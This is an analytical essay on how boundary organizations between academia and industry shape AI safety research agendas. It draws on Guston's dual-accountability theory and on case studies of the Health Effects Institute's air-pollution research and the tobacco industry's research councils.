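# How boundary organizations between academia and industry have shaped AI safety research agendas

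## What a boundary organization is

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause harm and how people can prevent it. Researchers work on training systems to do what their developers and users intend (alignment), explaining what happens inside a trained model (interpretability), testing models for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer systems, and keeping control of a system that might act against its operators. Companies, universities and nonprofit organizations all do this work, and each has something the others lack. The frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models and include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have the models, the computing power for large experiments and the details of how they trained each system. Universities educate most of the researchers, and a tenured professor can publish a result that embarrasses a company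 without losing their job. Nonprofits, many of them funded by philanthropy, can pay people to work on questions that fit neither a company's product schedule nor an academic department.

Much of the exchange between companies and universities goes through intermediaries such as fellowships, university institutes, joint funds, conferences and outside evaluators. These intermediaries help set the AI safety research agenda, meaning the questions the field treats as worth funding, staffing and publishing. Social scientists call an intermediary a boundary organization if it works between two social worlds, includes people from both and answers separately to each. A boundary organization can enable knowledge transfer, in which problems, methods, data and people move between the two sides when they otherwise would not have. It can also undergo capture, in which one of its backers lastingly shifts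 its choices towards that backer's interests and away from the organization's stated purpose. The theory that helps distinguish transfer from capture grew out of studies of farm advice, air pollution and climate treaties.

### Boundary work and boundary objects

Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, asked how scientists separate science from other activities in practice, when money or authority depends on it. Philosophers and sociologists had spent much of the twentieth century looking for a feature that sets science apart. Gieryn studied what he called boundary work, in which scientists attribute selected characteristics to science to mark off some other activity as non-science. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall, for instance, presented science as empirical and useful when competing with the Church for public esteem, but as abstract and pure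 when competing with engineers, whose steam engines and telegraphs seemed to owe little to laboratories. Gieryn did not call this bad faith, since science is all of those things and Tyndall chose which to emphasize according to his opponent.

A case from 1982 is closer to the line between universities and industry. Officials in the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet military was using American research, and they had begun to restrict what scientists could present and publish. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, with members from science, industry and government, responded that the government should leave universities alone. It argued that universities produced knowledge for its own sake, and that the damaging leaks came from equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade. Elsewhere in its report, the panel reminded legislators that American technology depended on university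 science and noted that federal funding for that science had levelled off about fifteen years earlier. Gieryn observed that the panel sharpened the line between university science and technology when it wanted autonomy and blurred it when it wanted support. Anyone who describes an AI research group as "independent", or a project as "safety" work rather than product development, is drawing a similar line, and it is fair to ask how the group or project benefits from the label.

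Groups with different aims can work together without agreeing about much. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, traced how this happened at the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, which Annie Alexander founded in 1908. Its first director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence about how environments shape the distribution and evolution of species. Amateur collectors wanted to camp, collect and conserve, trappers wanted payment, and university administrators wanted money and prestige. Hardly any of them needed to know Grinnell's theory to cooperate, because they worked with the same objects.

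Star and Griesemer named these boundary objects, which are "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" yet robust enough for everyone to recognize. They distinguished four types. The museum's indexed collection was a repository, from which each party could take what it wanted. The idea of a species was an ideal type, vague enough to fit any specimen. California had coincident boundaries, since collectors filled the state's outline with trails and campsites while biologists filled it with ecological "life zones". The fourth type was the standardized form that a collector completed for each animal. Grinnell's rules for collecting covered how to record a find but not why it mattered, so an amateur could follow them without training in evolutionary theory, and a professional could still use the result.

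AI research has boundary objects too. One is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A company can use a benchmark to compare two versions of its model, a doctoral student can publish a result on it, and a regulator can ask about the score, even if the three disagree entirely about how dangerous the model is.

The museum is also an early example of a patron's power. Alexander paid for the museum, hired and dismissed its staff, chose the expedition sites and handled relations with the university's governing board. She cared about how the staff preserved specimens but, to judge from her letters, very little about the content of the theory, which left Grinnell wide freedom there. So a funder can control the resources without dictating the conclusions. But Alexander's choice of expedition sites still limited Grinnell's freedom, because it determined which animals his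 theory had to explain.

### Guston's three criteria

If the line between science and politics lies wherever people manage to draw it, either side may intrude on the other. Guston (2001), in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, called the two dangers the politicization of science and the scientification of politics, meaning that people in one enterprise start to copy the other's norms without reflection. Boundary objects give some protection, but only while both sides choose to use them. Nobody has a measure of how much blurring of the line is healthy.

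Guston defined a boundary organization by three features, which *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) sets out. It gives people the opportunity, and sometimes the incentive, to make and use boundary objects. People from both sides take part in it, alongside professionals who often mediate between them. And it has distinct lines of accountability to each side. The last feature does the most to distinguish boundary organizations from other bodies. A company's outreach office can host mixed committees and publish shared benchmarks, but it is accountable only to the company.

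The reasoning comes from principal-agent theory, which treats an organization as a chain of delegations. A principal delegates work to an agent, supplies the resources and can take them back. The principal regularly faces two problems. Before the work starts, the agent knows more than the principal about its own competence and leanings (hidden information, or adverse selection). Once the work is under way, the principal cannot see everything the agent does (hidden behaviour, or moral hazard). Principals respond with monitoring and with incentives that tie the agent's rewards to what the principal wants. When there is a single principal, both remedies make the agent more obedient. But if there are two principals who want different things and the agent slants its work to please one, the other has a reason to notice and the means to punish it, so the agent does best with work that both can accept.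 This arrangement, called dual accountability, is meant to keep either principal from directing the work alone.

County agricultural advisers on the American High Plains are a concrete example of this arrangement. David Cash, then a doctoral candidate at Harvard, studied them in nine counties of Nebraska, Kansas and Texas, where farmers were draining a shared aquifer. He interviewed more than 80 people and surveyed 220 advisers for the work he presented at the workshop. A state agricultural college employs each adviser, while an elected county committee helps set the adviser's priorities and can recommend that the college hire or dismiss someone. The adviser therefore needs the goodwill of both the scientists and the farmers. But the college makes the final decision, and the adviser's formal accountability to the committee may matter much less than the college's control of the payroll.

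Guston illustrated this with the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency of the US Congress where he had once worked. Legislators needed technical analysis that they were poorly placed to check. A committee chair could not easily tell beforehand whether an analyst favoured the other party (the hidden-information problem) or follow how the analyst chose evidence during a study (the hidden-behaviour problem). But Democrats and Republicans both sat on the office's governing board and used its reports. Each party could monitor the work on its own behalf, and a study that favoured one would have put the other's support at risk. Staff responded with a strategy of neutrality, negotiating partisan differences within each study and producing reports that either party could use for its own purposes.

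In 1995 a new Republican Congress abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, primarily, in Guston's account, as a sacrifice to fiscal discipline. The office's design had kept it neutral but could not prevent its closure. Two principals balance each other only as long as neither can shut the organization down alone, and a party with a majority in both chambers could cut off the office's funding. The office is also more an analogy for a boundary organization than an example of one, because both principals were politicians and scientists had no comparable control over it.

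A larger difficulty is that Guston judged success by whether the organization satisfies both sets of principals, which leaves out everyone else who relies on the results. Charles Powers, who helped create the Health Effects Institute, an air-pollution research body that the US Environmental Protection Agency and carmakers jointly fund, made this point at the workshop. He said that environmental groups, local communities and the car workers' union also had a stake in the institute, and that a boundary organization must put competent truth-seeking above its own survival. William Clark of Harvard asked for reviewers from outside the structure to check whether one principal has "stolen the agenda". Their worry applies directly to AI, where a company and a foundation could both be content with a research programme that never studies a risk to the public.

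### From government to firms, and from two sides to many

Guston had drawn his boundary between science and politics. *Boundary Organizations* (O'Mahony and Bechky, 2008) extended the idea to firms. O'Mahony and Bechky interviewed and observed people in four open-source software projects that collaborated with companies defending proprietary software. The communities and the companies kept their divergent interests but found some that converged, and they worked together on those through boundary organizations that the communities designed. The parties had to manage four matters: governance, membership, ownership and control over production. Ownership had little place in Guston's scheme, but it becomes unavoidable once one of the principals sells a product. A company may also be unwilling to describe its hardest research problems where competitors can hear. Some biomedical bodies deal with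 this through mediated revealing, in which an intermediary discloses the problems without identifying the firms that raised them.

Companies and universities make only two sides, and Clark Miller, then at Iowa State University, doubted that two sides were ever enough to describe a boundary organization. His example, in the report by Guston and colleagues, was the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice, which serves the UN climate convention. The treaty describes it as a source of expert advice, but its members were government delegates who acted more like a legislative subcommittee for scientific matters. They took advice from other bodies and evaluated it. They helped negotiate what countries should count as greenhouse gas emissions and how, a choice that is both technical and political. They also decided which questions belonged to experts and which to governments, and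 this division kept changing as participants criticized and defended it.

Miller concluded that Guston's model treats science and politics as two fairly uniform, self-contained domains whose existence needs no explanation. That view is too static for a body with many boundaries that shift as people work. It also makes boundary organizations look weaker than they are. It emphasizes their need to borrow credibility from both sides, but the climate body had real power over how scientists produced knowledge and how governments made decisions. Miller proposed studying "hybrid management" instead: who combines facts and values into a standard, who exposes the assumptions behind a scientific claim, who assigns decisions to which institution, and who vouches for the result before different audiences.

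The objection is strong for AI safety. A fellowship may answer to two rival companies, a foundation and a university, and a mentor may hold posts in more than one of them. Organizations within industry have different interests, as do those within academia. Accountability still matters, however, because one can find out which principals are able to withdraw something the fellowship needs, no matter how many it has.

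Later research moved partway towards Miller's position. *Toward a General Theory of Boundary Work* (2010), by Clark, Tomich and colleagues, including Guston, examined an international programme on farming at the edges of tropical forests and identified six kinds of boundary work. It sorted them by the number of sources the knowledge came from and by whether the knowledge was used to advance understanding, support one person's decision, or support a negotiation between parties with different interests. It also reported wide agreement among researchers that boundary work succeeds more often when people from all sides have a meaningful part in setting the agenda. The evidence for such generalizations is thin. Clark and colleagues noted that most of it came from case studies of single local or national efforts in a few rich countries, and Guston had described the 1999 workshop as a plausibility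 probe, not a formal test of whether boundary organizations help transfer knowledge.

### Three tests of useful knowledge

A boundary organization's success can be measured by whether it satisfies its principals and whether outsiders have reason to use what it produces. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, proposed three tests. Information is salient if it bears on a choice someone faces and arrives in time. It is credible if it meets standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy. It is legitimate if the process behind it was fair and took account of the values and concerns of the people it affects. Different audiences judge all three differently.

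Each test has a threshold, and a high score on two does not make up for failing the third. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific review, had little influence on the governments that were parties to the biodiversity convention because it pursued questions they did not care about. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change worked hard on its credibility in its early years, but participants from developing countries still objected that the process included too few of their scientists and perspectives.

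The tests can also conflict. When decision makers help to frame a study, researchers are more likely to answer the right question, but the answer looks less scientific. Excluding decision makers may raise credibility but reduce salience. This problem is acute in AI safety research, where company staff often know best which failures appear in real systems. Their involvement can make a project much more salient, but it also gives sceptics a reason to discount the findings.

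Cash and colleagues added that people who cannot check a result for themselves judge its credibility "by proxy", from the process, the participants and the organization's record. Readers of AI research often cannot check a result, because repeating an experiment may require a model that only its developer holds. The organization's structure then becomes part of the evidence. It does not settle whether a finding is true, but readers without access to the model have little else to judge by.

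### Five questions, and a comparison

Five questions can cover both Miller's many boundaries and O'Mahony and Bechky's issues of ownership and control. They work for a farm adviser or an AI fellowship.

1. Who pays? The share matters, and so does the length of the commitment. A principal that supplies a tenth of the budget for ten years has less leverage than one that supplies half of it and renews every spring.
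2. Who picks the questions? A committee may choose freely among proposals and still have no say over the call that invited them. Alexander left the theory to Grinnell and kept the choice of expedition sites.
3. Who controls the data or the model access? Model access means permission to study a company's model beyond what ordinary customers get, including unreleased versions or internal workings. A company that contributes no money can still decide which experiments are possible.
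4. Who can delay publication? A right to review a paper for trade secrets or security risks may be reasonable, but a delay with no fixed limit can do the work of a veto.
5. What happens if one principal leaves? The Office of Technology Assessment passed for independent until a single party could close it. If an organization would collapse on the departure of one company, its staff presumably know that when they choose what to study.

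The answers show who could influence a research agenda, but it is harder to establish whether anyone did, because that depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a company and a foundation open a joint fund for interpretability research, and over three years the topic's share of AI safety papers rises from 10 to 25 per cent. The fund may not have caused the whole rise, since new tools may have made the topic easier to study and students may already have been moving into it. If the share would have reached 20 per cent without the fund, the fund accounts for five of the fifteen points. The figure could be lower still if the grants went to people who would have done the same work with other funding.

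Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the fund, so they have to estimate it. They can compare successful applicants with those who narrowly missed, but rejected applicants may find money elsewhere. They can compare the funded topic with similar topics that had no such fund, but a similar topic may shrink because its researchers left for the funded one. They can also extend the trend from earlier years, but AI changes so quickly that old trends are unreliable.

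Even a well-measured change in a research agenda could come from either capture or knowledge transfer. At the workshop, Clark counted such a change among the signs that a boundary organization works. Academics who turn to a problem that matters to a company may have learned of a real danger that only the company could see, or they may have dropped a question that mattered more to everyone else. To tell which happened, researchers have to compare what the new work displaced with the organization's stated purpose.

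Influence can also be present when the share of papers stays steady. If a fellowship's mentors steer researchers away from a question that they would otherwise have studied and that would embarrass a company, the publication record won't show it. A list of the proposals the fellowship rejected, with the reasons, would be better evidence.

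## The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute in Boston has funded research on air pollution since 1980, with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the vehicle makers it regulates. Most accounts of how the institute works come from people close to it. Terry Keating, then a science fellow at the EPA, told its early history in the workshop report by Guston and colleagues. Greenbaum (2022) described its rules in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* while serving as its president. Congress's auditors and the National Academy of Sciences have also reviewed the institute and were less satisfied with some parts of it.

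### A duty to prove safety

In the late 1970s the EPA and the car industry were fighting over emission limits and the science behind them. One source of conflict was the limit on carbon monoxide. *Status of EPA's Air Quality Standards for Carbon Monoxide* (1984), a review by Congress's auditors at GAO, reports that the EPA set the limit in 1971 based on a study suggesting that low exposures affected the central nervous system, and that critics later questioned the study's reliability. Greenbaum described the research of the period as "dueling, defensive science".

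Congress put more pressure on carmakers with the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act. According to Keating, the amendments told the head of the EPA to ban any new vehicle or part that threatened public health, and required manufacturers to prove that their products did not. The provision in the U.S. Code is narrower. It forbids manufacturers to meet emission limits with any control device or design feature that "will cause or contribute to an unreasonable risk to public health". A device that removes one pollutant can produce another, so carmakers had to know what their emission controls were putting into the air.

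Manufacturers needed evidence about the health effects of emissions, but the EPA did not trust their research. Charles Powers, then an executive at the engine maker Cummins, and Michael Walsh, who ran the EPA office responsible for vehicles, proposed an independent institute that would do the research for both. They took the idea to the heads of the large car companies, and the institute opened in 1980.

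The government and the industry each paid about $3 million a year. The total hardly changed over the next two decades, largely because the founding agreement had no provision for raising it. The government's half came from one agency, while the industry's came from 24 manufacturers in 1986 and 28 in 2000, so no single company could close the institute by withdrawing.

### The board and the committees

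The first chair of the board was Archibald Cox, the Watergate special prosecutor whom President Nixon had dismissed for pursuing the White House tapes. He stayed until 2001. The presidents of Stanford University and Bell Labs served with him on the board, which Keating called the institute's "guardian of credibility". Few people could have suspected Cox of giving in to a government or a car company.

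The board also separates the sponsors from the science. The EPA's head and the main industry sponsors must both agree to its members, so each side can veto the other's candidates. Once appointed, the board chooses the scientific committees without consulting the sponsors. A study then goes through six steps.

1. The research committee and the staff ask the sponsors what they need to know. The institute now combines the answers with requests from other interested parties in a five-year plan.
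2. The committee turns these needs into research topics and publishes a call for proposals.
3. Outside scientists and the committee assess the proposals, and the board gives final approval to the committee's choices.
4. The institute signs a contract with each research team. The contract lets the institute shape the scope of the work, specify what the team must deliver and make separate teams collaborate. Staff and committee members follow the study as it proceeds and audit its quality.
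5. The team submits a report on every analysis it performed, including those that found no effect. A separate review committee examines the report and commissions further reviews from outside.
6. The institute publishes the report with the review committee's critique beside it. The researchers remain free to publish in journals as well.

The sponsors can influence the plan, but they do not select, oversee or review studies. This prevents a carmaker from suppressing an unwelcome result or an EPA official from rushing a convenient one through review. The critique is useful to readers who can't judge a statistical model because the specialists who write it neither did the research nor chose the researchers.

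The institute also takes no positions on policy, even though it exists to inform policy. Greenbaum explained that the board feared that if the institute had once argued for a stricter limit, readers could dismiss its next finding as support for a position it already held.

The sponsors can still leave a question out of the plan. According to Powers, the institute also took a long time to learn to involve the other groups with a stake in its work.

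### High quality, low relevance

*Air Quality Standards* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the institute had completed four projects and had 49 under way at an estimated cost of $15 million. EPA and industry officials told the auditors that the work was credible and objective. Because industry matched the EPA's funding, each federal dollar bought two dollars of research. But the EPA rated "at least 44 percent" of the research as highly relevant to its current regulatory questions, and the auditors suggested that the EPA and the institute talk more openly.

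In 1993 the National Academy of Sciences found the same weakness. According to Keating's summary of its review, the Academy judged the research to be of high quality but not relevant or timely enough. By the criteria that Cash and colleagues later proposed, the institute had credibility but lacked salience. Its safeguards may have been partly responsible. Contracts, audits and two rounds of review take time, and a committee that keeps its distance from regulators may not hear what they have to decide next year.

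The academy recommended a more varied agenda, a strategic plan, broader leadership, better relations with the sponsors and money from outside the car industry. It also told the institute to relax its insistence on equal funding from the two sides. The institute added board members with links to other communities, began raising money more widely and expanded its annual meeting. Its charter had confined it to "the health effects of emissions from motor vehicles" (quoted in Watson, *Project History and Organization*), but it now began to look at other sources of pollution. It kept equal funding as its normal practice until at least 2000.

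The institute also began to reanalyse other people's data. This increased its relevance more than a better planning process could have, because it could then work on a study that regulators were already using.

### Reanalysing the Six Cities and Cancer Society studies

In 1997 the EPA set its first limits on fine particles, specks less than 2.5 micrometres across that come largely from burning fuel. It relied partly on two studies that compared death rates among adults in different cities. The Harvard Six Cities Study, which Douglas Dockery and colleagues published in 1993, followed 8,111 people for 14 to 16 years. The American Cancer Society study, which C. Arden Pope and colleagues published in 1995, followed about 552,000 people from 1982 to 1989. Both found higher death rates where the air held more fine particles.

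Critics argued that the researchers had not properly accounted for smoking or inactivity, and that a few years of pollution readings could not represent a lifetime's exposure. Industry representatives and members of Congress wanted the raw data. Some insisted that anything produced with federal money should be public, while others replied that the researchers had promised participants confidentiality.

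Under pressure from the EPA, the holders of the data turned to the institute. James Ware, a dean at Harvard's school of public health, wrote to Greenbaum in April 1997 to request a reanalysis and offer access to the Six Cities data. Clark Heath of the American Cancer Society later did the same for its study. Each man had co-written the study he was asking outsiders to check.

The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes the arrangements. The board appointed a nine-member panel led by Arthur Upton, a former director of the National Cancer Institute. It excluded anyone affiliated with the two studies, but did not automatically exclude scientists who had spoken publicly about the proposed limits. Thirteen teams applied. The panel considered whether applicants had done research to support one side of the dispute,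 worked closely with the original researchers or helped to write the EPA's scientific case. It chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. A separate advisory board, with members from industry, government, universities and nongovernmental organizations, commented on the plan of analysis.

Data access took until March 1998 to settle. The institute, the panel, Krewski's team and the original researchers all signed a memorandum with these main terms:

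- The original researchers kept ownership of their data, and nobody could pass it on without their written consent.
- Krewski's team could use all of it, but only in a dedicated, secure computing facility, and had to return or destroy its copies at the end.
- The team owned the new data it generated, and the institute could keep copies and share them as long as they did not reproduce the original records.
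- The institute's reviewers could see the data if they signed confidentiality agreements.
- The original researchers could answer questions and publish comments beside the results, but they took no part in the reanalysis.

Krewski's team first audited a sample of the records and repeated the original calculations. The estimates below are relative risks. A value of 1.26 means that the death rate was 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one, after adjustment for differences such as smoking.

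| Study | Difference in fine particles between cities | Original estimate | Reanalysed estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Six Cities | 18.6 micrograms per cubic metre | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| American Cancer Society | 24.5 micrograms per cubic metre | 1.17 | 1.18 |

The audit found a few coding errors that made no material difference. The team could not audit the Cancer Society study's pollution readings, so it built a new set from historical records and got essentially the same results.

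Matching numbers confirmed the original researchers' calculations but not their choice of model, so the team tried many other models. Adding variables such as physical activity and marital status changed little. The link between fine particles and death was stronger among people who had not finished high school. In the Six Cities data, the link weakened substantially but remained statistically significant when the team accounted for the fall in pollution over the years of the study.

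The Cancer Society data produced the most awkward results. Neighbouring cities tend to have similar air and similar death rates, and a model that ignores this can produce misleading estimates. The link between fine particles and mortality shrank when the team corrected for this similarity. It also shrank when they added sulphur dioxide to the model, a gas that comes from many of the same sources and had its own persistent link with mortality. Krewski's team concluded that more than one component of city air might be responsible for the deaths. The institute's reviewers agreed, but warned that the correction for geography might have gone too far for pollutants that spread over whole regions, as fine particles do.

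The reanalysis upheld the association but made it less certain which pollutant was responsible. The institute has since simplified its account. In a passage marking the 25th anniversary, the Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes the work as having "confirmed the studies' original findings" and omits sulphur dioxide.

Scientists on both sides of the reanalysis accepted enough of the result to work together. Krewski and his colleague Richard Burnett joined Pope in a longer follow-up of the Cancer Society participants, published in 2002. Their collaboration is good evidence of mutual trust, though it also means that the reanalysts were no longer outsiders. The manufacturers kept funding the institute when they were free to leave, though this falls short of an endorsement.

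Politicians were harder to satisfy. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* reports that Congress, and the EPA itself, aggressively scrutinized the Six Cities Study for using "secret science". The reanalysis could not answer that complaint, because the public still could not see the participants' records. People who distrusted Harvard had to trust a Canadian team and a panel in Boston instead. The EPA had also moved from relying on the study to attacking it, and a boundary organization has little protection when one of the bodies it answers to changes its position.

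### The institute and the EPA in 2025 and 2026

EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) reports that the agency gave the institute $25 million for 2015 to 2020. The agency's next known commitment, in September 2025, was $15 million over five years, according to the contract-tracking site HigherGov. That is $3 million a year, the same as in the early 1980s, although consumer prices have roughly quadrupled since then.

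According to the institute's accounts, its main air pollution programme received $2.2 million from the EPA in the year to June 2025, down from $4.3 million the year before, while industry contributed almost $5.3 million. The EPA's share of their combined funding had already fallen from 45 per cent to 30 per cent. The agency also paid $5.1 million for a separate programme on the effects of energy production. Including that money, it supplied more than half of the institute's total income, but this does not restore the balance between EPA and industry funding in vehicle research. The institute spent about $2.5 million more than it received that year.

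The institute still did better than many. The administration had proposed cutting the EPA's 2026 budget by 54 per cent, from $9.14 billion to $4.16 billion (McGuire, Freedhoff and colleagues, 2025, *EPA Proposes Significant Budget Reduction for Fiscal Year 2026*). In May 2025 the agency cancelled the work of Jane Clougherty, who studies the health effects of air pollution and extreme heat (Truthout, *This Researcher Studied How Climate Change Hurts Children*). That autumn it ended, without public explanation, a National Academies contract on cumulative impacts, the combined effects of pollution and other burdens on a community (NYU Law, 2026). The institute's energy programme had published its own guide to assessing cumulative exposures in September. Industry backing may have protected the institute, but nobody outside the EPA can tell.

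The new grant's terms keep the committees and the peer review, and they list "protecting and bringing back American auto jobs" among the funding goals. That phrase is one of the agency's general priorities, so it is weak evidence of pressure on any particular study. The sponsors now disagree less, which is a bigger change. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, which had supported its climate rules for vehicles (Resources for the Future, *Losing the Endangerment Finding*). In June large carmakers backed an EPA proposal to delay stricter limits on other exhaust pollutants by two years, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). In July the agency proposed looser rules for heavy trucks, which trucking groups welcomed (Domonoske, 2026, *EPA proposes weakening heavy-duty truck pollution rules*).

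Guston's argument for dual accountability depends on the two principals wanting different things. If both prefer looser rules, neither has much reason to complain when the institute neglects a hazard. So far its publications show no sign of such neglect. The annual report for 2025 highlights a study led by Perry Hystad of Oregon State University, which found that national tailpipe rules had probably reduced harm to newborns. The report presents this result as further evidence in support of such rules. But the institute chose that study years earlier. Any effect of the new alignment would appear first in the calls for proposals it issues under the new grant, about one a year until 2030. In November 2026 the institute was still inviting applications for research awards and planning its next conference, according to its *Announcements* (2026).

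### What depended on the regulator

Much of the institute's design needs no regulator. Any research funder can use separate committees to choose and review studies, require a report on every analysis, and publish a critique with each report. The memorandum on data access was a private agreement, and a company and a university could sign something similar. The institute has reused its structure to study oil and gas production, as HEI Energy explains. However, the EPA pays for much of that work, so it doesn't show whether the structure can work without a government sponsor.

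The regulator's power was the main influence on the sponsors' motives. Carmakers were paying for research that could show their own products were harmful, and they had no say over who did it or what came out. They had a reason to accept those terms because the law required evidence of safety and the EPA would not believe evidence they produced themselves. The agency had a reason to share control because manufacturers would contest any limit based on its own science.

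Powers later founded another organization that fits this explanation, the Institute for Evaluating Health Risks. According to The Scientist's *Ex-EPA Official Heads New Institute on Health Risks*, it grew out of Proposition 65, a 1986 California law that restricts toxic substances but exempts those shown to pose no significant risk. A company could therefore gain from credible evidence of safety here too. But the two institutes are not independent cases because they share a founder, and Powers's skill at persuading executives may have mattered as much as the law did.

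The Six Cities reanalysis depended on the regulator in another way. The institute could not force Harvard to share its data. Harvard offered it after the EPA had urged the university to let others check it, while the agency was preparing a national limit that relied partly on the study. Without a pending regulation, industry would have had less reason to demand the data and Harvard less reason to provide it.

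The balance between the institute's sponsors depended on both the law and the EPA's willingness to use its powers against the manufacturers, and the agency's recent proposals suggest that it is less willing than it was. If so, the institute's committees can keep working to the same standards, but they lose the protection of having two sponsors who watch each other. An AI research fund sponsored by several companies could copy all six of the institute's steps and still lack a sponsor with the power to keep an unsafe product off the market.

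## The tobacco industry's research councils

American cigarette companies funded health research for more than four decades through bodies in which regulators had no part. The Council for Tobacco Research opened in 1954 and the Center for Indoor Air Research in 1988. Each had a board of scientists who reviewed proposals from universities, much as the Health Effects Institute's committees did, but each could also fund projects without the board's review.

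Outsiders know about the second route because lawsuits in the 1990s forced the companies to release millions of internal papers. Lisa Bero did much of the analysis of those papers and summarized it in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*. Bero's sponsors, the American Cancer Society and a University of California programme on tobacco-related disease, had a position of their own. *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister* presents the companies' side. It is the written testimony that the council's last scientific director gave for the defence in a federal racketeering case. The two accounts differ over the council's purpose but agree on much of how it worked.

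### The Council for Tobacco Research

Seven cigarette companies and seven other tobacco businesses, including growers' and warehouse associations, founded the council in January 1954 as the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. They announced it in hundreds of newspapers with an advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". The industry said publicly that the committee would fund independent research into whether smoking caused lung cancer. According to Bero, papers from Brown & Williamson, one of the founders, show that it was a public relations project meant to convince people that the danger had not been proved.

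The cigarette companies' representatives sat on the council's board and set its budget each year, and until 1991 every chairman was a retired tobacco executive. The council had no laboratory and gave grants to scientists at medical schools, hospitals and research institutes. A Scientific Advisory Board of outside researchers rated the applications, and the scientific director chose which ones to fund on their advice. McAllister testified that the company representatives took no part in these choices, with one exception he knew of. In 1978 they authorized the council's lawyers to check that projects stayed within what the council could legally do. For several years those lawyers reviewed some of the applications, and McAllister understood that they also represented at least one of the companies.

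The larger exception was the special projects, which began in 1966. Company lawyers chose many of them and helped design the research and spread the results, and the advisory board did not review them all. Bero puts the spending at $14.6 million or more between 1972 and 1991. In a 1978 memo to Brown & Williamson's chairman, the company's general counsel, Ernest Pepples, wrote that one purpose of the projects was to recruit researchers and physicians who could testify for the industry in court or before legislators. Gladys Kessler, the federal judge who decided *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), concluded that this was their main purpose, in a passage that SourceWatch's *CTR Special Projects* reproduces.

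Law firms also paid for research directly. In *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program*, Bero and colleagues (1995) examined Brown & Williamson documents obtained from an anonymous source, Congress and a former officer of its sister company, British American Tobacco. They concluded that scientific merit played little role in the choice of outside projects. Some of the research law firms funded looked for causes of smokers' illnesses other than smoking, such as genes, stress and low-protein diets. The documents are strong evidence about the projects that lawyers handled, but much weaker evidence about the advisory board's ordinary grants, which may well have gone to good scientists for good reasons.

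The council had two of the three features in Guston's definition of a boundary organization. Scientists and company representatives both took part in it, and they shared a grant programme that each could use for their own purposes. It lacked the third feature, accountability to both sides, because it answered only to the companies. A university could refuse a grant, but it couldn't remove the chairman or stop a special project. The advisers had authority over the grant applications they reviewed, but not over spending that bypassed them.

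### The Center for Indoor Air Research

By the late 1980s the industry's most pressing problem was secondhand smoke. Takeshi Hirayama had linked it to lung cancer in 1981, and in 1986 both the US Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences concluded that it caused disease. Philip Morris, R. J. Reynolds and Lorillard set up the Center for Indoor Air Research in 1988, and a Swedish tobacco company joined in 1994. The center's stated mission was to sponsor "quality, objective research" on indoor air, including tobacco smoke, but the center deleted the reference to tobacco smoke in 1992.

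The center labelled its grants by who had approved them, so Barnes and Bero (1996), in *Industry-funded research and conflict of interest*, could directly compare projects approved by scientists with those approved by tobacco executives. They looked at each project's subject, whether it supported the industry's position and how the industry used it.

| | Peer-reviewed projects | Special-reviewed projects |
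|---|---|---|
| Who reviewed them | A board of scientific advisers | The center's directors, who were tobacco executives |
| Awards, 1989 to 1993 | $11,209,388 | $4,022,723 |
| Subject | 70 per cent studied indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke | Almost two-thirds were related to secondhand smoke |

The executives' projects were also more likely to support the industry's position and to be used in its arguments against smoking restrictions. Most of them measured how much smoke people were exposed to rather than whether it made them ill. The industry often claimed that exposure was too low to cause serious harm, and these projects could supply figures for that claim. The industry presented data from two of them at federal hearings on indoor air in workplaces, and data from a third at a congressional hearing on smoking in aircraft. Six researchers funded by the center testified at government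 hearings, and all of their statements supported the industry.

Because the same companies paid for both kinds of project, the difference must come from the choice of projects, not from industry funding alone. The comparison does not show that executives changed anyone's results, and they didn't need to if they could pick studies that were likely to help. However, a congressional subcommittee found that someone had altered and fabricated data in one study the center funded, which had concluded that good ventilation could keep air clean with moderate smoking.

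The peer-reviewed projects are harder to interpret. Barnes and Bero suggested that the industry may have paid for them to gain credibility and to divert attention from tobacco smoke, a motive they inferred from the pattern of grants. Bero later said, at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), that none of the peer-reviewed research was about secondhand smoke, although the earlier figure allows for up to 30 per cent. The center also supported some health research that could have embarrassed its sponsors. *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing* lists a 1990 grant of $389,805 to a Tulane University researcher for a study of how asthmatic children fare when their parents stop smoking.

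### How the two bodies closed

State governments closed both bodies by suing the companies that paid for them. In June 1997 the cigarette makers agreed with several state attorneys general to support a federal law that would have dissolved the council, and its chairman stopped approving new grants. Congress did not pass the law. In May 1998 the companies settled a case with Minnesota and agreed to close the council, which formally dissolved on 6 November. The Master Settlement Agreement, which 46 states signed with the companies later that year, confirmed this and required the center to shut down within 45 days of final approval.

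McAllister recalled that several dozen scientists wrote or called after the council dissolved to ask how to apply for money, and one received a reply as late as 2003. Many researchers presumably saw it as one funder among others. The willingness of good academics to take a company's money is therefore poor evidence that a programme is independent.

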